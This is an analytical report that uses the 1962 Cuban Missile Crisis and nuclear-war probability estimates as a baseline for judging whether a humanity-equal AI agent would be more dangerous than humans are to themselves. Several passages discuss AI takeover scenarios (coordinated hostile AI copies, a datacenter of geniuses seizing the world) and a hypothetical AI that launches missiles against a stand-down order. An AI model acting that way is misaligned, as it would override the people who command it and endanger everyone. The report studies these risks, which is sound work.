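# Would an Agent Equal or Superior to Humanity Be More Dangerous Than Humanity Is to Itself? The Cuban Missile Crisis as a Benchmark

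## What is being compared

Since the mid-twentieth century, humans have been able to kill a large part of their own species. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) dates this change to the first atomic explosion, when the threat from human conduct overtook the threats from nature. The best-known close call since then is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

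Only humans took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Many AI researchers now expect large numbers of machines that can do most human intellectual work at high speed, and some fear that these machines will pursue goals of their own. Would sharing the world with them be more dangerous to humanity than humanity already is to itself? The crisis offers a benchmark because it is probably the closest humanity has come to destroying itself.

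In this report, an agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as a person, a state or an AI system. Human self-destruction means mass death or extinction that humans bring on themselves by their acts or errors, with nuclear war as the main example. The baseline risk is the risk humanity would pose to itself if no new agent appeared.

### Three questions in one

"More dangerous" is ambiguous here, and people who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes answering different questions.

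- The size question: is the danger from the new agent larger than the baseline risk?
- The total question: does humanity's total risk rise once the agent exists?
- The share question: once the agent exists, does it account for more of the total than humans do?

A small example shows how the answers differ. If humans cause a catastrophe in ten of a hundred possible versions of the next century with no new agent, the baseline risk is 10 percent. The table gives invented figures for what happens when each of three kinds of agent is added, with each catastrophe counted once, under whoever caused it.

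| Agent | Catastrophes humans cause | Catastrophes the agent causes | Total | Agent's danger above baseline? | Total risk higher? | Agent the larger share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Restrains human wars | 3 | 4 | 7 | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves human conduct alone | 10 | 4 | 14 | No | Yes | No |
| Sets off an arms race | 15 | 12 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the world where the agent restrains wars, it is the leading cause of catastrophe, but its arrival made that world safer. In the arms-race world, the agent is a bigger danger than humans used to be, but humans remain the leading cause because their rivalry over the agent has made them more dangerous. Whatever the figures, if the risk from the agent alone exceeds the baseline, the total risk must exceed it too, so a yes to the size question means a yes to the total question. Answering the share question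 doesn't answer either of the others.

The share question also requires deciding who was responsible for a catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI into four sources: people who use AI to do harm, competition that pushes companies and states into unsafe uses, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AIs that humans cannot control. Humans are mostly at fault in the first three. Responsibility is harder to assign in a scenario from the psychologist Bradley Love's *Fear humans, not artificial intelligence*, where an AI in charge of American missiles mistakes a reactor meltdown for a Soviet attack. When ordered to stand down, it takes the president's shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches. Love blames human incompetence, but someone else could as easily blame the AI.

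One workable distinction is between an AI's own goals and the goals of the people using it. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, separates what powerful AI systems might themselves intend from what terrorists or dictators might do with obedient ones. Under this rule, only what the agent brings about in pursuit of its own goals counts toward its share, and it counts even if careless humans built the agent. Love's launch therefore falls on the human side.

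The total question is only about how many catastrophes happen, so it needs no such rule. Its answer is also what anyone deciding whether to build the agent would most want to know. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* answers it in AI's favour, arguing that advanced AI is more likely to help against existing threats to humanity than to add a new one.

All three questions depend on a baseline that describes a world without the new agent, and from about now on nobody will be able to observe such a world. The decades after 1945 are the nearest substitute, which is much of the reason for going back to 1962. Published estimates also need to be sorted by whether they include the new agent. Ord puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the present one. The earlier figure is close to a pure baseline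 plus a little natural risk. The later one already includes AI, so comparing AI's danger with it would count AI on both sides.

### Which disaster

Whether humans or AI rank as the greater danger can depend on which outcome is being compared. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. Extinction is the end of the human species, though some forecasts also count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

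Existential catastrophe is a broader category, which Ord defines as the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would cause that loss, and so would a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers the simpler definition, which counts only human extinction, and finds at least two problems with it.

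These distinctions matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but perhaps nothing worse, because billions of people would be left to rebuild. An AI that took permanent control of the world without killing anyone would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but a forecast that covers only deaths would leave it out.

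The crisis of 1962 was a near miss, meaning an event that could have led to disaster but was stopped by some safeguard, decision or accident. The disaster in this case would have been nuclear war. Ord thinks the danger was grave, but he warns that treating the chance of war as the chance of humanity's end is "a large and needless exaggeration." Estimating a baseline risk from the crisis also requires estimating how often such crises occur, how often one turns into war, and how many people the war would kill.

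### What would count as humanity's equal

A coequal agent is an agent, or a population of agents, whose overall ability to achieve its goals against opposition roughly matches humanity's or a great power's. A more capable agent is one that would usually win a conflict of goals with all of humanity. The first definition includes great powers because humanity seldom acts as one agent, and the parties to the 1962 conflict were states.

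Neither definition includes the agent's goals. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, and it might be weak or strong. Most of the fear is about AI that is both misaligned and strong.

"Roughly matches" sounds vague, and unequal nuclear arsenals are a good test of it. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense at the time, recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that at the start of the 1960s the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. Some officers in Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, thought this twenty-to-one lead should allow a first strike, an attack so overwhelming that the enemy could not do unacceptable damage in reply. A plan for one existed, but McNamara and President Kennedy found it unacceptable because even a small number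 of surviving Soviet weapons would have killed more people in American cities than any responsible leader could tolerate.

According to *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a summary that draws on McNamara and the historian Raymond Garthoff, the missiles in Cuba gave the Soviet Union a theoretical ability to destroy 80 to 85 percent of American strategic weapons in a surprise attack. The remaining American weapons could still have destroyed the Soviet Union.

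So the two states were coequal for the purposes of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making clear that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm in return. Neither could expect to win without suffering such harm. Deterrence depends on how many warheads would survive an attack, so comparing total stockpiles would have given the wrong answer, and still would. China has about 620 warheads, and *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026) notes that even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile. But Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China may have begun to deploy a few warheads with its operational forces, apparently to strengthen its ability to strike back.

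The power to hurt, however, is only one part of coequality and cannot substitute for the rest. SIPRI credits North Korea with perhaps 60 warheads, enough to cause a terrible disaster. These make the country dangerous to attack, but they do not give it a great power's ability to get what it wants.

A single AI system with the abilities of one capable person is nowhere near equal to humanity, because no single person is either. Ord writes that a human being alone in the wilderness would be nothing exceptional, and that "it is not a human that is remarkable, but humanity." Human power comes from cooperation among millions and from knowledge handed down over generations, so adding or removing one mind changes it very little.

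An AI of ordinary human ability could still be dangerous, because danger depends on an agent's position as well as its capability. In 1962 a submarine captain of ordinary ability came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and an AI in his position would have held the same power. A comparison based only on capability will therefore misjudge the danger from less capable agents.

Software, unlike a captain, can be copied by its owners. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, considers an AI that can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and something like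 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

A million copies is a more modest case and harder to judge. At human skill and speed, they would amount to one worker for every eight thousand people alive, with no territory and no army, which is comparable to a small country at best and hardly a coequal agent. But the systems Amodei describes would run in millions of instances, each more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million of them would do the thinking of 10 to 100 million brilliant people, though factories, laboratories and other slow parts of the physical world would hold them back. Amodei concludes that such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. On that judgement, it would be at least coequal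 with humanity and might be more capable than all of it.

But a million copies make one agent only if they work together. If they serve a thousand rival companies and governments, they are a labour force, and most of their power belongs to their employers. Karnofsky assumes both coordination and hostile intent in order to ask what would follow. Much of his argument depends on the assumption of coordination, because he answers the hope for a balance of power among AIs by saying that only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter. That is true only if the AIs side with one another.

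### How the crisis entered the debate about AI

Ord's book opens aboard the submarine. He concludes from the episode that human power has outgrown human wisdom, and a few pages later he lists AI among the emerging technologies that may pose a much greater risk in the coming century. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their survey of AI risks with the same submarine and the same officer, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused to approve the launch. They write that AI may become as destructive as nuclear weapons, and that they do not want survival to depend on luck again, as it did in the Cuban crisis.

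Both works first compare AI to the bomb, a dangerous thing in unready hands, whereas Amodei compares it to the rival state. Unlike a state, a bomb has no aims, and nobody has to guess how it will respond to a threat. Both texts later discuss AI as an agent, but their accounts of 1962 support the claim about human carelessness much more directly than any claim about machines with goals.

The best-known pairing of the two dangers is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Martin Hellman, a pioneer of modern cryptography; and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.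 The statement lists AI with nuclear war but leaves open which is worse, so it answers none of the three questions. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and described the risk as "on scale with nuclear war."

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website fast.ai the next day, objected that the harms AI already does should come first. Someone could accept that claim about priorities and still think the long-run danger is very large. Another early objection, Moran Cerf and Adam Waytz's *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, addressed the comparison directly. It argued that humans are still more likely than machines to start a nuclear war, and that an AI should be judged by whether it does better than people, whereas critics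 tend to ask whether it is perfect.

The Cold War record has also been used to support this side of the argument. Love cites the mistakes that humans almost made in those years as grounds for fearing humans. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cuban crisis and two scares in 1983. It argues that each time a human showed better judgment than the doctrine of the day, and that an AI trained on that doctrine might have launched nuclear weapons. It adds that counting on humans to show such restraint every time would be imprudent.

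## What happened in October 1962 and how close it came to nuclear war

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed three missile sites under construction in western Cuba. Analysts in Washington recognised the layout from launch sites in the Soviet Union, as an essay in The New York Review of Books recounts. On the morning of 16 October, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told President Kennedy about the sites.

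Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while he debated with a group of advisers that became known as ExComm. Most of them, including Kennedy, at first favoured bombing the missiles and then invading, according to Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter that uses the crisis to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war. Kennedy pressed newspapers to hold back what they knew, and the extra days gave him time to see where an attack might lead. His staff prepared two versions of his address to the nation, one of which announced that the air force had already struck. On 22 October he delivered the other, which announced a naval blockade of Cuba under the milder name of "quarantine."

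Both sides then prepared for war. Strategic Air Command raised its airborne patrols from 12 bomber flights a day to 66, each carrying three or four thermonuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019). On 24 October the command went to DEFCON 2, the second-highest of five levels of military readiness. Soviet ships carrying missile equipment turned back before reaching the blockade, but the Soviet troops already in Cuba kept working, and their commander later reported that by 27 October they could have fired from all 24 launchers. More than 100,000 American troops gathered in Florida for a possible invasion.

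Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered on 26 October to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he also publicly demanded that the Americans remove their own missiles from Turkey. That day, 27 October, was the worst of the crisis. Soviet forces shot down one U-2 over Cuba, another strayed over Siberia, and American destroyers forced a nuclear-armed submarine to the surface. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, recommended air strikes and an invasion. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would promise not to invade and would also remove the missiles from Turkey, as long as Moscow kept their removal secret. Khrushchev accepted the next morning. The slowness of these exchanges led the two governments to set up a hotline in 1963.

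### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried 21 conventional torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo, according to a Soviet naval report published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) puts the nuclear torpedo's power at roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. The American navy did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

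On 24 October Washington told Moscow that US ships would drop small, harmless charges to signal submerged submarines to surface. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that Soviet captains said decades later they never got the message, but Peace News writes that it reached the submarine B-59. On 27 October US destroyers caught B-59 with its batteries nearly flat. Some of the charges they dropped were louder than the procedure allowed. An officer of the destroyer *Beale* recalled that his crew, annoyed at having to use practice charges, had packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that they would explode beside the hull.

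In the popular account, the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that war had begun and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. He needed the consent of the two other senior officers on board, and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused.

Most of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes heat of 45 to 60 degrees Celsius, men fainting "like dominoes" and an explosion stronger than the rest. Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo, ordered him to assemble it for battle and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov recalls no vote or refusal.

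Arkhipov gave his only known public account at a Moscow conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive published it in English in 2022. In that account, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997), he places the danger after the submarine had surfaced. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised platform where he and Savitsky stood, firing more than 300 shells and blinding the men with searchlights. Arkhipov said Savitsky might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been firing at it or around it. But Savitsky was too dazzled to give any orders, and when he could see again, it was clear that the shells were passing alongside.

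Arkhipov never mentioned an order to ready the nuclear torpedo, or any part he played in stopping one. He had reason to omit them, because he was defending the navy against a 1995 newspaper article that he considered a smear. The National Security Archive (2022) reads his talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the weapon. That reading seems fair, because Arkhipov himself asked why the submarine had not used its weapons. But he described what a captain might have done, which is weaker evidence than a statement of what Savitsky did.

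Other submariners go further. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 that Savitsky, on the conning tower, had called for the torpedo. The historian Serhii Plokhy used the recollections of Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, its navigator, in *Nuclear Folly*, and Peace News summarises them.

| Witness | Where he was | When the danger came | Did Savitsky order the torpedo readied? | What ended it |
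|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On board, below | Before surfacing | Yes | Savitsky calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Arkhipov | On the tower with Savitsky | After surfacing | Does not say | Savitsky saw that the plane was firing past them |
| Ketov | On another submarine | After surfacing | Yes, but the order never reached the torpedo officer | A signalman blocked the stairs and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
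| Leonenko and Mikhailov | On board, below | Before and after surfacing | Yes, both times | Savitsky changed his mind the first time; the second time Arkhipov saw an American apology and stopped him |

Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the American destroyer *Cony*, supported part of the last version. He remembered flashing an apology to the submarine on his captain's orders.

Documents from the time establish that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, that the destroyers dropped charges and that the submarine surfaced on the evening of 27 October. They do not mention any order to ready the torpedo, and the Soviet commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted that December. The only evidence for the order is therefore recollections that became public more than thirty years later. Three men who were on board recall it, which makes it fairly likely, though Burr and Blanton note that the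 other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given it. The claim that Arkhipov calmed him down also has reasonable support. Arkhipov's formal refusal, the best-known part of the story, has the least support.

Even after a genuine order, several steps would have remained before an explosion. One officer slept beside the torpedo and carried the only keys for loading it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms*. Savranskaya says that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch. The captains' spoken instructions allowed them to use the weapon if an American attack had holed the hull, which had not happened to B-59. But these safeguards depended on exhausted men in foul air who could not reach Moscow. Orlov thought an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate launch. Burr and Blanton expect that the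 United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with its own nuclear weapons, and American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board.

### Two spy planes

A Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down the U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The Joint Chiefs believed Moscow had escalated deliberately, but two Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order on their own, according to a 2022 press report on the National Security Archive's website. ExComm had agreed earlier in the week that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait, and only that decision prevented an American attack on Soviet troops, though nuclear use would have required further steps after such an attack.

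The other U-2 was collecting radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Near the North Pole, the aurora dazzled its pilot and his compass gave wrong readings, so he flew over Siberia by mistake. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the Americans sent F-102 fighters to bring him home. Ground crews had armed the F-102s with nuclear air-to-air missiles, as they routinely did under the raised alert, but the Joint Chiefs did not know this when they ordered the launch.

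A fight between the two groups of fighters could therefore have turned nuclear without a decision in either capital, and the main safeguard would have been the American pilots' discipline. Moscow might also have mistaken the lost plane for a scout ahead of a bomber attack, a fear Khrushchev raised in his letter to Kennedy the next day. The U-2 turned back in time, and the fighters never met.

### The warheads Washington did not know about

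The Soviet forces in Cuba also had tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American planes photographed a Luna launcher on 25 October, but military planners discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. Analysts mistook the cruise missiles for ordinary coastal defences. They also thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were over 40,000.

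As far as anyone knows, commanders in Cuba could not have fired the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but nothing physical stopped them from firing the tactical weapons. It is less clear whether they had permission. A draft order of 8 September would have let them use the tactical weapons against an American attack if they could not contact Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, a general who had helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally. On 27 October Malinovsky forbade any use without an order from Moscow.

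The Archive takes this ban as indirect evidence that commanders had believed they were free to fire, and concludes that they would almost certainly have used the weapons against an American landing. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because by the time an invasion could have begun, commanders were under explicit orders not to use them. But a commander under bombardment and cut off from Moscow would still have had the warheads and the means to fire them, and the telegraphed order would have been the only restraint on him.

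McNamara learned about the weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992 and had to grab the table to steady himself. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) reports that McNamara then put the chance that a U.S. invasion would have led to nuclear war at 99 percent. That figure is far too precise, but his shock is understandable. The Joint Chiefs had recommended invading, and Kennedy refused without knowing about the weapons, which were the strongest argument against it.

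This danger also outlasted the settlement of 28 October. Soviet leaders at first meant to leave the tactical weapons in Cuba, and later planned to train Cubans to take them over. According to Hellman, the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy on 16 November that their forces were in an "optimum posture" to invade. The warheads were still on the island. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, became worried about his Cuban allies after Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American planes. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade giving Cuba the weapons, a law he had probably made up. The warheads left on 1 December.

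### The Okinawa launch order

A more recent story, if true, describes the closest call of all. John Bordne, a former missile mechanic on the Japanese island of Okinawa, says that American crews there received an order on 28 October to launch their nuclear cruise missiles. *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015), an article by the disarmament campaigner Aaron Tovish in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, brought his account to a wide audience and put the number of missiles at 32.

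Bordne says that the codes were correct, but that his captain, William Bassett, became suspicious because most of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. When a lieutenant at another site went ahead with the launch, Bassett sent two armed men to stop him. The order had come from a major. Bassett then asked him to confirm or cancel it, and the major cancelled it.

Bassett is dead, and nobody else has confirmed the story. Six airmen who served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis disputed it in Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*. The Air Force said its historians could find no record of it. The Japanese news agency Kyodo had reported that a second member of the crew confirmed the order. But when Stars and Stripes found this man, he said he had been in the power room and heard nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

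There are also technical objections to Bordne's story. In his rebuttal, *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025), a former missileman who served in Germany, quotes an officer posted to Okinawa a few years after the crisis who said that crews had no launch keys and did not know their targets. Bordne's story depends on Bassett reading a target list. Mindling also found no evidence for Bordne's claim that Pacific forces went to DEFCON 2.

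None of this quite disproves the story. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, pointed out that a lack of records would not settle the matter, because organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. Even Mindling thinks something unusual may have happened on that shift. If Bordne is right, one captain's doubts kept a valid order from leading to a nuclear attack. But estimates of how close the world came to war should leave the story out, because it rests on a single disputed memory.

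### What the participants' odds meant

Kennedy's estimate is the most quoted. He later said that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him "between one in three and even," according to *Kennedy*, a 1965 biography by his speechwriter and adviser Theodore Sorensen. He did not specify nuclear war. The estimate is no longer always credited to Kennedy, and the Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to historians judging in hindsight.

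In his 1988 history *Danger and Survival*, Bundy put the risk of escalation to nuclear weapons far lower, at no more than about one in a hundred, because both leaders were prudent and had firm control of their forces.

Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear use, so both could in principle be right. But if those chances were one in three and one in a hundred, only about three in every hundred such wars would have turned nuclear. That is hard to believe of a war in Cuba, given the 98 tactical nuclear warheads there. Kennedy never knew about those warheads, and Bundy's book came out four years before Gribkov revealed them.

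McNamara's 99 percent assumes an invasion. Even if the true figure were only 50 percent, Bundy's estimate could be right only if the chance of an invasion was at most one in fifty. Toton and Scouras report that McNamara at one point considered an invasion "almost inevitable," so Bundy's figure looks too low. But all three figures were personal judgements, and even if Bundy's was too low, that doesn't make Kennedy's a measure of the risk of nuclear war.

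### Caution or luck

Historians disagree about whether the leaders' caution or good luck kept the peace. The answer affects how the crisis should count toward the baseline risk. If caution was enough, the danger depends heavily on who is in charge, but if luck decided the outcome, careful leaders might not prevent the next disaster.

Sorensen credited statecraft, and much evidence supports that view. Kennedy chose a blockade over an attack, did not retaliate for the lost U-2 and gave up the missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev turned his ships around, forbade the use of tactical weapons and accepted a settlement that looked like a defeat. The strategist Thomas Schelling believed that nuclear wars come from decisions, and that leaders grow more careful as war gets closer. Katzenstein recounts that the film director Stanley Kubrick asked Schelling soon after the crisis how a nuclear war could plausibly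 start, and Schelling could not think of a way.

McNamara disagreed. "It was luck that prevented nuclear war," he says in Alpha History's *Robert McNamara reflects on the Cuban missile crisis* (2003), adding that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro had all been rational. Sagan's research in military archives supports him. On 25 October a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, signalling nuclear war, and pilots were heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them. Three days later radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, because someone had loaded a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan accepts that Kennedy may have been prudent but denies that he had the control over American weapons that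 Bundy's estimate assumed.

The role of luck can be overstated. Nobody launched anything in response to the false alarm in New Jersey, and in most of these incidents other people and safeguards could still have prevented a weapon from exploding. Toton and Scouras describe an optimistic view in which the system could handle such close calls, and note that nobody has worked out how likely the incidents they examine were to lead to nuclear war. Skill also mattered. If Leonenko's account is correct, Arkhipov was still on the tower to see the American signal by luck, but he needed skill to read it correctly.

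The leaders' decisions prevented an invasion and a reprisal for the U-2 shot down over Cuba, but they had almost nothing to do with the safe outcome on B-59 or over Siberia. Both of those incidents grew out of military operations the leaders had approved or allowed to continue. Kennedy's patience gave diplomacy time to work, but it also kept forces on high alert for longer, which gave more chances for something to go wrong. Katzenstein, drawing on the psychologist James Blight, argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev settled largely because they had come to fear a war that neither wanted and neither could be sure of preventing.

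## Turning near misses into a yearly probability of nuclear war

Kennedy's and Bundy's odds were for a single crisis, but a baseline risk has to be a rate over time.

The simplest method is to count past nuclear wars. There has been one, which ended with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) therefore calculates a historical frequency of one in 72 years, but rejects it as a guide to the future because the United States was the only country with the bomb in 1945 and had no nuclear retaliation to fear. No country is in that position now. Counting only the years in which both sides could retaliate gives zero wars, but few people would conclude that the risk is zero.

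The alternative is to break the path to war into steps, some of which have already happened. An analyst estimates how often the first step occurs and how likely each step is to lead to the next, then multiplies these numbers. If a dangerous quarrel breaks out once every ten years and one quarrel in five leads to shooting, the chance of shooting is about 2 percent a year.

A yearly rate also has to be compounded over longer periods. If nuclear wars occur at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At 1 percent a year, that is 63 percent over a century. The chance is below 100 percent because some centuries would have two or more wars and others would have none.

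### Hellman's calculation

Hellman published a calculation of this kind in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) and explained it for students in a 2012 course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. To keep the work manageable for one person, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba.

Hellman found three events in the fifty years from 1960 that could have set off such a crisis: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for a missile defence system in eastern Europe. Three events in fifty years is a rate of 6 percent a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of such an event leading to one at one in three. He put the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent.

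The low end is 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.10, or about 0.2 percent a year, and the high end is about 1 percent a year. Over a century, these yearly probabilities compound to 18 and 63 percent.

Hellman based the range of 10 to 50 percent on what participants in the Cuban crisis said about the danger. Their statements supported anything from 1 to 50 percent, but he discounted the optimists, including Bundy, because they had not known about the nuclear torpedoes or the tactical weapons on the island. The yearly rate is proportional to this probability, so using Bundy's 1 percent instead of 10 percent would cut the result to a tenth of Hellman's low figure.

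| Chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use | Nuclear use, per year | Nuclear use, over a century | Full-scale nuclear war, over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 2% | 0.2–1% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 18% | 2–10% |
| 33% | 0.67% | 49% | 6–28% |
| 50% | 1% | 63% | 10–39% |

The other two terms also depend on 1962, though less obviously. Suppose Hellman had found six potential triggers instead of three. The first term would double to 12 percent and the second would halve to one in six, so their product would stay at 2 percent a year. However many triggers he counts, the product is one Cuban crisis in fifty years. With only one event, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year. Hellman allows that 1 or 4 percent could also be argued, but that range is much narrower than the data support.

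The last column of the table includes the chance that the first use of a nuclear weapon grows into full-scale war. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on Hellman's work, gives only the three terms up to that first use, which could be as limited as one nuclear torpedo at sea. Hellman's full model adds escalation as a fourth term, which he again puts at 10 to 50 percent. This lowers the range to between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. He compares this risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure every year.

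There is no historical record from which to estimate the fourth term, and experts disagree about it. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts estimated how hypothetical crises in 2029 might escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and pitted the United States against China, Russia or North Korea. The participants gave a probability for each step leading to a nuclear attack on an American state. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop at an early stage than to escalate fully. But in one of the Chinese scenarios, their estimates of the probability of all-out war ranged from about 1 in 11 to roughly 1 in 10²¹, a difference of twenty orders of magnitude.

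Some of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance arrives at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each 1 percent arrives at one in ten billion. Hellman's model has fewer steps, so its estimates vary less, but modest disagreements about each term still produce a large disagreement about the product.

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out Berlin, Korea, Kashmir, Taiwan and every false alarm. That would be right if his estimates for the Cuban case were reliable. If they are too high, they raise the result while the omissions lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

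Hellman's later estimate covers all causes and is higher. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), he puts the yearly risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 percent for the period before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He argues that 10 percent would be too high and 0.1 percent too low. At 10 percent, the world would have had only one chance in four hundred of getting through the previous sixty years without such a war. At 0.1 percent, it should expect to last a thousand years, with ten to twenty crises as bad as the Cuban one in that time, and Hellman thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive that many.

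The argument against 10 percent a year is strong, but the one against 0.1 percent is weaker because Hellman's own figures give a result close to 0.1 percent. He puts the chance that a crisis like 1962 becomes a full-scale war at more than 10 percent. With one such crisis every sixty years, a 10 percent chance gives about 0.17 percent a year. To reach 1 percent a year from these crises alone, more than half of them would have to end in full-scale war.

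Hellman also estimated that each year of the war in Ukraine carried the same risk as a round of Russian roulette, or one in six. The next three years of the war passed without nuclear use. Under his estimate, the chance of that was 58 percent, so it is only weak evidence against his estimate.

### Fourteen routes to war

Baum and colleagues try to cover every route. Their model has two main branches. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first anyway. In the other, it wrongly believes that an attack has begun and fires what it takes to be a reply. The total rate is the sum of the two:

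λ(war) = λ(threats) × P(first strike, given a threat) + λ(false beliefs) × P(launch, given a false belief)

The first branch has six scenarios, because the conflict can begin as a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis short of war, and the states involved can escalate each of these on purpose or by accident. The second branch has eight scenarios. Four start with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as a terrorist bomb or an accident with a weapon, and four start with a false alarm. Of the fourteen scenarios, only the three with deliberate escalation involve no mistakes, and deterrence works best against those three.

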